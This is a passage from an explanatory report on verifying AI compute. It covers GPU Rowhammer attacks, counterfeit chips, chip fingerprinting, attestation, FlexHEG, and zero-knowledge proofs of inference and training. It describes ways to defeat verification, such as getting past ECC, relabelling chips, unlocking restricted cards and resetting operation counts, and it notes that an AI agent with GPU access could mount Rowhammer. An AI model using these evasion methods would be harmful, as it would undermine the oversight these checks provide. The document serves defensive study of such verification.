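| GeForge | 2.2 | Control of the machine, IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 5.6 | Control of the machine, IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 94.8 | Control of the machine, IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 14,311 | Crashes and extra privileges, ECC on |

With ECC off, Lin and colleagues found 387 places across four card models where two bits flipped within the same 16 bytes, and two places where three did. With ECC on, they caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000. Each error stops all the programs on the card until someone resets it, and recovery in a cloud can take up to 20 minutes. After 512 such errors, or nine in one bank, the card reports itself as defective. At one an hour, an attacker would reach 512 in three to four weeks.

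The attack can also get past ECC without a crash. After detecting an uncorrectable error, the card takes about 10 milliseconds to stop, and an attacker's program can use the corrupted data in that time. Lin and colleagues showed that an ordinary user can exploit this delay, along with the rarer triple flips, to gain extra privileges on an A6000 with ECC on.

The attacker needs only permission to run programs on the card, which a cloud customer has and an AI agent with access to a GPU would have. Rowhammer mainly threatens honest operators, who could unknowingly vouch for a result that another user corrupted. A dishonest prover has little use for the attack, since it can alter its own machines more easily.

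These results are for one type of memory, GDDR6, on workstation cards of NVIDIA's Ampere generation (the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000). GPUHammer found no flips on an RTX 3080 laptop GPU, which also uses GDDR6, or on an A100, a data-centre accelerator that uses HBM2e, a form of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacked beside the processor. The H100, H200 and B200, on which companies train large models, also use HBM. Nobody is known to have flipped bits on any of these accelerators with Rowhammer.

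This is only weak evidence that they are safe. The A6000 looked almost immune in 2025, with two flips per bank, but a better attack a year later produced about 7,000 times as many. Researchers at ETH Zurich showed that HBM is also vulnerable in principle by flipping bits in HBM2 chips in 2023, although they used a laboratory board that gave them direct control of the memory, which a program on an A100 does not have.

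### Counterfeit and relabelled parts

Counterfeit parts are usually made for profit rather than spying, but they still matter to a verifier because they make a machine's identity and performance uncertain.

The largest public investigation of counterfeit parts is the US Senate Armed Services Committee's inquiry into military electronics, which reported in May 2012. It found about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeits in 2009 and 2010, involving more than a million parts, some of them in military aircraft. More than 70% of the parts the committee could trace led to China. Many were old chips that had been removed from discarded circuit boards, sanded down and printed with new markings. In a related test, government investigators posed as a company and bought 16 parts online. None was genuine, and four carried part numbers that the investigators had made up.

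Onur Aksoy's case shows that counterfeiters can also defeat a manufacturer's checks. Aksoy, a Florida businessman, ran at least 19 companies that sold fake Cisco network equipment from China and Hong Kong. Most of the devices were older, cheaper models that counterfeiters had altered to resemble newer ones. The counterfeiters had added pirated Cisco software and, in some devices, components meant to get around Cisco's tests for genuine hardware. The operation took in more than $100 million, and its products reached hospitals, schools and the US military. In May 2024 a court sentenced Aksoy to six and a half years in prison.

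The sellers in these cases wanted devices that worked well enough that nobody would complain. Neither case produced public evidence of a deliberate backdoor. But the fakes reached sensitive military systems through ordinary purchasing, and an attacker could deliver a backdoor by the same route.

There is much less public evidence about counterfeit AI accelerators. Osborne reports that counterfeit chips are entering global distribution channels. In 2025, repair technicians described consumer graphics cards sold as RTX 4090s that contained older chips with re-engraved markings. These were frauds against individual buyers and do not show that fakes have reached large AI clusters. A company that orders thousands of accelerators directly from the manufacturer is harder to cheat than someone buying a used card online.

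Under an agreement between states, the prover itself might want to use counterfeits. Suppose a state declares 10,000 accelerators at a site, and inspectors count 10,000 with the right labels. If 1,000 of them are relabeled older chips, the state can run 1,000 genuine accelerators at a secret site and still pass the count.

Measuring the site's total performance might not expose the swap. If a genuine chip performs 1,000 trillion operations a second, a relabelled one performs 300 trillion, and one chip in ten is relabelled, the site would be only 7% slower than declared. The operator could blame cooling or the network. Testing chips one at a time would work better, since each fake would be 70% slower than declared.

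A chip can also be more capable than its label indicates. NVIDIA's CMP 170HX is a cryptocurrency mining card with the same processor design as the A100, but with severe restrictions and only 8 GB of usable memory. *FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026) presents a way to remove these restrictions, which unlocks 64 GB of memory and 200 trillion operations a second. The card is genuine and its label is accurate, but an inspector who counted it at its official performance would badly underestimate it. A speed test would not help if the prover restored the restrictions before the inspection, because the test only establishes a minimum for how fast the chip can run.

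### Recognising a chip by its timing

Inspectors could detect swapped chips if each chip had a mark that nobody could copy, and small manufacturing differences may provide one. Chips of the same design vary because no factory can make billions of transistors exactly alike, and this variation affects how quickly each part of a chip works. A program can measure the timing and use it as a fingerprint.

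*DRAWNAPART* (2022) used this method to distinguish supposedly identical GPUs through a web browser. It gave a slow task to one of the GPU's execution units at a time and a trivial task to the others, then measured how long the whole job took. The sequence of timings differed between GPUs. The paper focused on online privacy because a website could use the method to track visitors.

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, adapt the idea to the monitoring of AI chips. An existing proposal locates a chip by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. A secret key stored inside the chip usually proves that the reply came from the right one. Someone with physical access might be able to extract that key, so Tee and Happel replace it with a fingerprint.

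Their program makes the GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter. The order in which the units reach the counter depends partly on tiny physical differences, so it varies from chip to chip. A random number called a seed determines which threads compete and how long each one waits, and a different seed gives a different fingerprint. Before a chip goes on sale, someone runs the program on it with many seeds and records the fingerprints. Later, the verifier picks a recorded seed that it has not used before and compares the chip's fingerprint with the recorded one. The prover cannot replay an old fingerprint because it belongs to another seed.

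Tee and Happel tested 24 NVIDIA H200 accelerators rented from a cloud service. They ran the program ten times with each of two seeds on every chip, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. They used eight of every ten runs as the record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. They identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from a single run, and 100% of the time (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%) when they took the better match of two runs.

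Those are good results for a first test, but 24 chips is a small sample. A large cluster may contain 100,000, and the more chips there are, the more likely it is that two have similar fingerprints. Even if accuracy stayed at 98.8%, the test would misidentify about 1,200 honest chips in such a cluster. At the lower end of the interval for paired runs, it would misidentify 1,500. Tee and Happel expect that larger numbers of chips would require more runs per chip. They have not established whether a fingerprint survives transport, a restart, a change of temperature or years of use.

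The running time is a particular problem for the location check. In a millisecond, light can travel 150 kilometres out and the same distance back, so each millisecond of uncertainty about when the chip finished adds as much as 150 kilometres to its possible distance. If the 2.9-second running time varied by 1%, the uncertainty would be more than 4,000 kilometres. A prover could also overclock the chip or find a faster way to run the program, then use the time saved to hide a longer signal journey. The method would fail entirely if the prover could simulate the chip well enough to predict its answers. Tee and Happel think ruling this out would take repeated attempts to break the system, ideally with the manufacturer's knowledge of how the chip works.

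Fingerprinting needs much less when it is used to detect swapped chips. The verifier can ignore the response time if an inspector is in the room and can see which chip is responding. The verifier does need a trustworthy record of each chip's fingerprint from before the sale, which the manufacturer would probably have to make. If someone altered a chip before its fingerprint was first measured, the altered chip would match its record.

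## First view: chips that vouch for their own work

A chip can identify itself by its timing or with a secret key, and it can use the key to sign statements about the software it is running. Supporters of on-chip verification want AI chips to produce such statements routinely. A verifier could then check a data centre's work without seeing the prover's models or repeating its computations.

### The case for on-chip verification

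O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, argue that hardware is a good place to apply rules about AI. People can copy data and algorithms freely, but chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. High-end AI chips for data centres were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so adding special features to them would not affect most other computing. Verification might also lead governments to loosen export controls, because they have less reason to block a chip's sale if they can see how it is used.

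An essay from the American think tank IFP compares today's AI market with the used-car market before the odometer. Buyers couldn't tell how far a car had travelled, so they were wary of every used car. Similarly, AI developers cannot prove how they trained a model without giving someone full access to it. According to the essay, mathematical proofs are far too expensive for AI at present, and there are many cheap ways to tamper with monitoring that lacks hardware support.

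Chipmakers already sell part of what these proposals need, under the name confidential computing. Its hardware features isolate a running program and its data from everyone else with access to the machine, including its administrators. Cloud customers use it to protect their data from the cloud provider.

Confidential computing suits verification because its designers assume a powerful attacker. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA's version is meant to withstand someone who controls the server's operating system and management controller and can rewrite the GPU's firmware or unplug the card. A prover has all of this access to its own machines. The design does not cover an attacker who opens the chip's package and probes the circuits inside.

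### Attestation, step by step

A remote verifier cannot see whether these protections are switched on. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, points out that without attestation, an operator could run the work unprotected, change the code before loading it, or run a different program that imitates the right one.

NVIDIA publishes few details of its system, so Gu and colleagues reconstructed much of it by intercepting messages between the software and an H100 accelerator. Attestation begins at manufacture, when NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the chip's fuses. Only a small security processor on the chip can read this key.

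When the chip starts, it performs a measured boot, in which each piece of software hashes the next piece and records the hash before running that piece. The record is usually a running total that software can add to but not reset. In a toy version, the total starts at 0. For each new piece, the chip multiplies the total by 10, adds the piece's number, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. If the firmware is 12, the operating system 45 and the application 30, the total goes from 12 to 68 to 31. If someone changes the operating system to 46, the final total is 41. The altered operating system cannot keep its number out of the total, because the firmware recorded it before running the operating system. With a real hash function, the altered operating system also cannot find something to add that would bring the total back to the expected value.

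The H100 then combines its secret key with some of the firmware measurements to create an attestation key, so different firmware would produce a different key. The verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, and the chip includes it in a report signed with the attestation key. The nonce stops the prover from replaying a report that the chip made before someone altered its firmware. The report has room for 64 measurements, each a hash of a piece of firmware or configuration.

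To rely on the signature, the verifier must confirm that the attestation key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA chip. A chain of five certificates connects the attestation key to the chip's permanent key, and the permanent key to NVIDIA's master key. The verifier uses its own copy of the master certificate, since the prover could have supplied a false one, and checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has withdrawn any of the others. Finally, it compares the measurements with the expected values that NVIDIA publishes. The iLOBleed rootkit could defeat a simple version check by displaying a false version number, but to pass this check it would need a valid signature on the right measurements.

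### A server that proves what it loaded

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a working system for servers with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Suppose a prover wants to show a verifier that such a server runs an agreed program. They first prepare an encrypted disk containing the program and record the measurements expected when the server starts correctly. A separate key server, which the verifier trusts, holds the key to the disk.

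When the server starts, the Intel processor measures the firmware, the core of the operating system and the other start-up files, and sends the signed measurements to the key server. The key server releases the disk key only if these measurements match the expected values. If someone has altered any of these components, the disk stays encrypted and the program cannot start.

A later check covers the GPUs, which produce a signed report that they are genuine and that confidential computing is on. Software on the server puts this report in a field of the Intel processor's own report, and the processor signs the whole report. The key server checks both reports to verify which program is running and that genuine GPUs are attached to it.

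The same field can identify an AI model. The agreed program hashes the model file, combines the hash with the verifier's nonce and places the result in the field. The verifier has read the program's code and knows from the measurements that this program is running, so it can accept the hash. If the hash matches that of a model that passed a safety test, the server has loaded the tested model.

Confidential computing must then protect the model from changes in memory like the one Eclypsium demonstrated. When it is on, an NVIDIA GPU blocks the rest of the server from accessing a protected region of the GPU's memory and nearly all of the GPU's control settings. Gu and colleagues tried to read all of the roughly 4.2 million addresses where an H100 could expose such settings. Only 1,042 still returned a nonzero value, but NVIDIA has not documented what most of them do.

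### Certificates for completed work

Attestation describes a chip's state at one moment. A workload certificate is a signed record of what the chip did afterwards. The simplest kind would contain only a quantity. For example, O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a meter on the chip could count clock cycles and the chip could sign the total. Other certificates might show whether a chip was training a model or running a finished one, or whether the training data included prohibited material.

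Baker and colleagues describe certificates that record where a result came from. For example, one certificate might show that certain code and data produced a model with hash M, another that the model with hash M passed a safety test, and a third that this model produced a particular answer. By matching M across the three, the verifier can link the answer to the safety test and the training data without seeing the model.

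Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on early versions of such records in April 2025, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). In EQTY Lab's approach, the server's processor and GPU sign a record of the software loaded at the start. They also sign a temporary key, which then signs any code or data loaded later.

Even if every certificate a prover shows is genuine, it could withhold the ones that reveal a violation. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip keep a protected count of the certificates it has issued. The verifier could also compare the certificates with the cluster's capacity. A cluster of 1,000 accelerators has 720,000 chip-hours available in 30 days. If the certificates cover 650,000, the prover must account for the other 70,000.

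Ensuring that a certificate describes the work correctly is harder. The prover would declare which parts of memory hold the model and the data, but it could disguise a forbidden model as harmless output. The chip's system software would therefore have to check the declaration against what the code does, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. Even one chip without this software could exchange data with the others and leave no record, so each chip would have to check its neighbours' credentials before communicating.

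### FlexHEG and the counting of operations

Petrie and Aarne propose moving these checks to a separate device. Their design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), adds a small chip called a guarantee processor, which monitors the accelerator and signs statements about its work. A secure enclosure protects both chips from tampering. In the most thorough version, everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through a component called an interlock, which the guarantee processor can read. The verifier then doesn't have to trust the accelerator's internal design.

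The guarantee processor can be much simpler than an accelerator, so its designers could publish the whole design for inspection. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it about 1/192 of the computing power of an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, enough to double-check one of that chip's 192 processing units. The interlock could be a modified network card, which would be easier to add to existing servers than a new part inside the accelerator.

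How strong the enclosure must be depends on the agreement. If the agreement only requires verifying past work, inspectors just need to be able to tell whether someone has opened the enclosure. If it requires enforcing limits on future work, the enclosure would have to detect a break-in and disable the accelerator, perhaps with a surge of voltage, before the intruder could remove the guarantee processor. The enclosure must also let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip.

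The FlexHEG proposal's most detailed example is counting the arithmetic operations used to create a model, a total that some regulations use as a rough measure of the model's capabilities. A single accelerator's activity does not show whether it is working alone or contributing to a huge training run, so each interlock logs every accelerator whose work could have influenced the data it holds.

The accelerators first switch off and on again to clear their memory, and each interlock starts its count at zero. Whenever an accelerator sends data, its interlock attaches its whole log. The receiving interlock adds any accelerators missing from its own log. If both logs list the same accelerator, it keeps the higher number, which is more recent because counts can only rise.

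Separate entries are necessary to avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back:

| Event | A's log | B's log |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 0 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
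| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |

A adds up its log and gets the correct total of 3,000. If each interlock had kept only a single total, B would have reported 3,000 and A would have added its own 2,000, giving 5,000. A log covering a million accelerators would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators routinely exchange.

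A prover could try to get around a limit by stopping just below it, exporting the partly trained model, and bringing it back as "data" for a new run whose count starts at zero. The interlock could therefore require an auditor's signed statement that incoming data did not come from earlier AI work, or accept only data whose hash an auditor had recorded at least three months before. Under the three-month rule, a prover that wanted to reach 10²⁷ operations with a limit of 10²⁶ would need ten runs and would wait more than two years in total between them.

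The count also depends on measuring each accelerator's operations correctly. Petrie and Aarne list several ways to do this, such as using the chip's built-in counters, the code sent to it or its power draw, but have not chosen one.

### What it costs and what is available

Confidential computing slows work only modestly, at least on a single server. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same jobs with the feature on and off on a server with eight B200 GPUs. A large language model ran about 1.5% slower on four GPUs and 3% slower on eight. Training on all eight took 10% to 13% longer, and 24% longer in one test with a lower-precision number format. The arithmetic ran at full speed, and most of the training delay came from encrypting the data that the GPUs sent each other.

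The slowdown was much larger for some jobs. It reached 14% when the model wrote short answers, and could reach 30% to 40% for software that nobody had adapted to confidential computing. Confidential mode also blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network card, so training across many servers would need a slower route. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this slowdown, which matters most for the largest training runs. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, and tested speed rather than security.

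Supporters also value the coverage, because a chip can record everything it does, while someone who recomputes a sample of the work can miss a violation outside the sample. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features offer the greatest transparency of any method they studied, because the other methods rely on inferring a chip's activity from outside. The records can also stay confidential. The UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to run safety tests on a model without exposing it.

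The parts now on sale provide attestation and some of the building blocks for workload certificates, but not FlexHEG. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne estimated that adapting existing components could take two to four years if it went smoothly. They expected that if manufacturers had to build the features into new accelerators, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in leading AI development. IFP's essay proposes a three-year programme costing about $30 million to produce a mature prototype. Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers might accept an overhead of 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances and 5% if regulations required it, but these figures are targets rather than measurements.

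### What must be true of the chip

A verifier can rely on a signed report only if all of the following are true:

- The chip's design has no hidden way to reveal the key or falsify a measurement.
- The factory made the chip according to that design.
- The key has stayed secret from everyone, including the staff who installed it and the chip's owner. An owner who could read the key could load it onto another chip and have that one answer instead.
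- The firmware is correct. A matching hash shows that the chip is running an approved version, but that version may contain a flaw. The first code to run also needs to be honest, because no earlier code has measured it.
- The certificate issuer is honest. NVIDIA could certify a key that belongs to an ordinary computer imitating a GPU, and it also controls the expected values and the list of withdrawn certificates.

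If these five conditions were independent and a verifier were 95% confident in each, it would be only 77% confident that all five hold.

FlexHEG still depends on these conditions, but it applies them to a smaller chip that is easier to inspect. It also requires the enclosure to work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that rival states could design the parts together, with each side justifying every choice to the other. If they could not cooperate that closely, each bloc could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Every accelerator would carry both processors and would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one would be of little use unless the other had it too. The duplication might raise the extra cost of an accelerator from 5% to 10%.

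### Why a signature does not check the arithmetic

Even when all five conditions hold, a signature proves only which chip made a statement. Suppose a worn circuit in an accelerator calculates 7 × 8 as 54. The chip's security processor, a separate circuit, still signs "54", and the signature verifies. The attestation report would not reveal the error, because it contains hashes of firmware and configuration, not results. A workload certificate would link the wrong answer to the right code and inputs, but it relies on the chip having run the code correctly.

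Recomputing the answer would reveal the error but not identify the chip that made it. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) similarly distinguishes checks of correctness from checks of identity. Petrie and Aarne's design can do both, because the guarantee processor recomputes a random part of each result and compares it with the accelerator's answer before signing.

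## Second view: outputs that carry a mathematical proof

A chip's signature is still valid even if its arithmetic is wrong, so supporters of the second view would test the answer instead of the chip. If wrong answers almost always fail the test, the verifier can accept a result even from a counterfeit accelerator with altered firmware, because the accelerator is outside the trusted computing base. The test must take much less computation than the original task, or the verifier might as well repeat the work.

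### Checking a matrix product

Most of the arithmetic in AI is matrix multiplication, and in 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check it that takes very little computation. Suppose an untrusted chip receives two matrices, A and B, and returns a matrix C that is supposed to be their product. The verifier picks a random column of zeros and ones, r, and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is correct, the two always match. The verifier multiplies B by r first and then A by the resulting column, so it never multiplies two matrices.

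Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the chip returns 51 instead of 50. There are four possible choices of r:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error caught |
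| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error caught |

The wrong matrix passes half the time, and no wrong matrix passes more often. Suppose one entry of C is wrong by d. Changing only the matching entry of r from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two sides by d. The difference can therefore be zero for at most one of the two values, so the error passes one round with probability at most 1/2. It passes k rounds, each with a new r, with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for 20 rounds.

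The prover must send C, or commit to it, before it receives r. If it received r = (1, 0) first, it could put any values in the second column undetected.

Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about n³ steps by the ordinary method, and each round of the check takes about 3n². When n is 10,000, the multiplication takes about a trillion steps and each round takes about 300 million, so 20 rounds take less than 1% as many steps as the multiplication.

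Many researchers expected that a better algorithm could close this gap by reducing multiplication to roughly n² operations, the same as checking. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI released a proof in November 2026 that the true exponent is 9/4, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. The result implies that checking will always take fewer operations than multiplying for large enough matrices, though the guaranteed advantage grows only as n^(1/4), which is 10 when n is 10,000. Maier adds that the result does not change practical computing, where the advantage is much larger because chips use slower multiplication methods.

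### From one product to a whole computation

Freivalds' check covers a single multiplication, and the verifier needs all three matrices. A language model performs thousands of multiplications in sequence, with other functions in between. Interactive proofs, in which a verifier repeatedly challenges a prover with random numbers, can cover the whole sequence. Many build on the sum-check protocol, which computer scientists developed around 1990 to check the total of a very long list of numbers.

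Suppose a prover claims that the numbers 3, 1, 4 and 5 add up to 13. The formula f(x, y) = 3 + x − 2y + 3xy produces these four numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1. It also has values elsewhere, such as at x = 7, and the verifier uses these to catch a false total:

1. The prover adds f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) and sends the result, 4 + 5x. The verifier tries x = 0 and x = 1, gets 4 and 9, and confirms that they add up to 13.
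2. The verifier picks a random x, say 7, for which 4 + 5x is 39. The prover must now show that f(7, 0) and f(7, 1) add up to 39. It sends f(7, y) = 10 + 19y, and the verifier confirms that 10 and 29 add up to 39.
3. The verifier picks a random y, say 4, for which 10 + 19y is 86. It then calculates f(7, 4) from the original formula, gets 86 as well, and accepts the claim.

A prover that claimed a total of 14 would have to send a false formula in the first step, such as 4 + 6x. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so unless the verifier picks the crossing point, the false formula gives a wrong value (46 instead of 39 at x = 7), which the prover must then defend. In the last step the verifier calculates the true value and sees the mismatch. Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime. If the verifier picks from two billion numbers, its chance of picking the crossing point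 in a given round is at most one in two billion.

The method saves no work on four numbers, but each round halves the problem, so a sum of a billion terms takes only about 30 rounds.

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum showed in 2008 how to apply sum-check to a computation arranged in layers. The verifier starts with a claim about the output. Checking this claim with sum-check requires a value that depends on the layer before. The prover supplies the value, and the verifier checks it by running sum-check on that layer. This continues back to the input, which the verifier knows and can use to check the last claim directly. The method requires no cryptography, so even a prover with unlimited computing power could cheat only by luck.

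### A slow chip that checks a fast one

*Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby and colleagues, 2016) applied interactive proofs to ASICs, chips designed for one task, that come from untrusted factories. A government might control a factory that can make only outdated, slow chips, and have to buy fast ones from a factory it does not trust. In the paper's system, Zebra, the fast chip performs the computation and produces a proof that the result is correct, and the slow chip checks the proof. For some real computations, the pair performed at least as well as the slow chip doing the computation alone.

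The arrangement is worthwhile only if the fast chip's lower cost per operation outweighs the extra operations needed for the proof. Suppose a job takes a billion operations, and proving it takes 100 times as many. If each operation costs 1,000 times less on the fast chip, the proof costs as much as 100 million operations on the slow, trusted chip. Checking the proof adds the equivalent of another 10 million, so the total is about a ninth of the cost of running the job on the slow chip. If the fast chip were only ten times cheaper per operation, the proof alone would cost ten times as much as running the job on the slow chip.

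Zebra's accounting also left out some preparation the verifier needs. Wahby and others counted it in a 2017 successor, Giraffe, and found that the method could still be worthwhile if the job contained dozens of identical parts running in parallel. AI fits this requirement well because a model applies the same operations to every token (a word or part of a word).

### Proofs that hide the model

An AI company can keep its model's weights secret by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct and reveals nothing else about its secret inputs. One way to turn sum-check into such a proof is to add random noise. The prover first commits to a random formula g and states its total. The verifier then picks a random number ρ, and they run sum-check on f + ρg. The noise hides f in the prover's messages, but if the claimed total of f is false, the claimed total of f + ρg will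 almost certainly be false too.

The verifier cannot compute the final value without the weights, so the prover commits to them beforehand and opens the commitment at the one point that the verifier needs. For functions other than addition and multiplication, the prover and verifier agree on a table of every permitted input and its correct output, and the prover shows that each input-output pair it used is in the table.

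*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) extended these methods to large language models. Its system took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes.

Proving has become much faster since. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) took 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove that a 32-billion-parameter model had processed 4,096 tokens correctly. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that handles a model with 401 billion parameters, though the model uses only about 16 billion of them for each token. The start-up Attestable has published similar speeds, but noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that these are early results with a limit of about 16,000 tokens.

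| System | Model size (parameters) | Hardware | Proving time per token | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | A100 | 0.39 s | Yes |
| Attestable (2026) | 31 billion | H100 | 0.019 s | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | RTX PRO 6000 | 0.023 s | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion (16 billion per token) | H100 | 0.009 s | Yes |

Some of the improvement comes from newer GPUs, and the proofs do not all cover the same thing. Sable checks every token of a reply and where the reply ends. By default, FlashProve checks only one token, the model's most likely continuation of a 1,024-token text, and would accept a reply that the provider cut short as a complete, shorter reply.

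The proving time per token also depends on the length of the text, because part of the total time is fixed. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) tested small GPT-2 models on an ordinary processor and reports that going from 4 to 32 tokens multiplied the proving time by only about 1.8. A proof for 16 tokens with the smallest model still took 104 seconds.

Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, so a provider could not prove every answer with low overhead. But if a proof takes 45 times as long, proving one answer in 450 would add only about 10% to the computing time. The provider would commit to all of its answers before the verifier chose which ones it had to prove. Alternatively, the provider could prove only part of each computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes proofs of randomly chosen layers and reports a single run on a 70-billion-parameter model.

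### Proving how a model was trained

Training is harder to prove because a run has a huge number of steps, and each one includes a backward pass, which computes how to change every weight. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* lists VeriLoRA, which proves a step of a light form of fine-tuning on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. A proof takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step. For full training, Baker and colleagues estimated an overhead of about 500,000 times. At that rate, proving a 90-day run would take more than 120,000 years on the same machines.

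*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this overhead by proving a property of the finished model. The developer commits to the weights before an auditor picks test questions, so it cannot tailor the model to them, and then proves the model's score. Liang and colleagues calculate a proving time of 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token test by adding up separate measurements of the parts. The proof would not reveal how the developer trained the model, so a developer that used ten times the permitted amount of computation could still prove its score.

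In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a way to verify the training itself. Their design is for pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and combines three kinds of evidence. They think a working prototype could be ready in about three years.

Before the run, the developer commits to the training procedure, the dataset and the initial weights. During the run, the accelerators hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step, and the developer publishes the hashes. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, separately fingerprints the data that machines send each other. Without the tap, the developer could publish consistent hashes for a run that never took place on those machines.

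The auditor then picks a training step, one of its results and some random entries in that result. The developer reloads the weights from that step, repeats the calculation and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the chosen entries follow from the declared procedure and match the published hashes and, where the data crossed the network, the tap's record. Each proof can also carry a running total of operations and show that this total is below an agreed limit.

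Proving only the chosen entries makes the method practical but leaves most of the run without a proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest checking 4,605 entries of a result. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all the wrong ones is about 10⁻²⁰. But if only one entry in a million is wrong, the check will miss the error more than 99% of the time. Freivalds' check would catch the same error at least half the time with a single random vector r, because every entry of the matrix can affect the comparison.

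They estimate that all this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Most of that comes from making the accelerators produce identical results when they repeat a calculation, an estimate based on measurements of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. They estimate that producing the proofs would cost an additional fraction of a percent of the training budget.

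The proposal lists 13 unsolved problems. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Many of today's most capable models depend on at least one of these. The network taps also miss traffic between accelerators in the same node.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the backward pass the riskiest problem, and write that nobody has proved it in zero knowledge for a model with a million or more parameters. They seem to have overlooked Kaizen, a 2024 system that Liang and colleagues include in their comparison. Kaizen proved complete training steps for an image model with 10.1 million parameters, at about 15 minutes per step. But the proposal needs proofs of the floating-point arithmetic that accelerators use, which Kaizen did not provide.

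### Exact proofs of rounded arithmetic

AI chips use floating-point numbers, which keep only a few digits and round the rest. Freivalds' check and sum-check both need exact equality, but rounding can make A(Br) and Cr differ slightly even when the chip has worked correctly.

The usual solution is to convert the model to whole numbers before running it. Solberg does this for Sable, where the proof works modulo a prime. Modulo 97, for example, 100 and 3 are the same number, so a prover could replace one with the other and still pass. Sable's prime is about 2³¹, and Solberg keeps every quantity small enough to prevent such replacements.

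The whole-number version is a slightly different model. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, its most likely next token matched the original 32-billion-parameter model's 86.3% of the time. The difference was smaller in tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, where whole-number versions of two related models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. Even so, a safety test of the original model would not automatically apply to the whole-number version that the provider runs and proves, so the provider would have to repeat the test on that version.

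*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead produces proofs for models running in their normal number formats. This avoids changing the model, but proving is slow. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving that the chip rounded correctly. Their method splits each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and digits, which are all whole numbers, and checks that the chip multiplied, added and rounded them according to the official standard. Each multiplication and addition requires about 90 equations, which is one reason they check only a sample of entries. They hope a recent version of sum-check for approximate calculations could eventually replace the sampling.

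### When the checking machine is compromised

Someone may also have altered the chip that checks the proof, and a trojan that always reported "valid" would make the proof worthless. But the checking machine is much easier to protect than a cluster of accelerators, since it can be slow, old and cheap. A single processor core can check one of Sable's proofs in 19 to 56 seconds. The verifier could repeat the check on a ten-year-old laptop, a new phone and a server from another country, and an attacker would have to compromise all three.

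A less obvious attack would make the verifier's random numbers predictable, as happened with the altered AMD processor that always returned 4. A prover that can predict the challenges can prepare false answers to them. Most practical systems avoid this by calculating each challenge as a hash of everything the prover has sent so far. The verifier then needs no random numbers, and anyone can check the same proof later.

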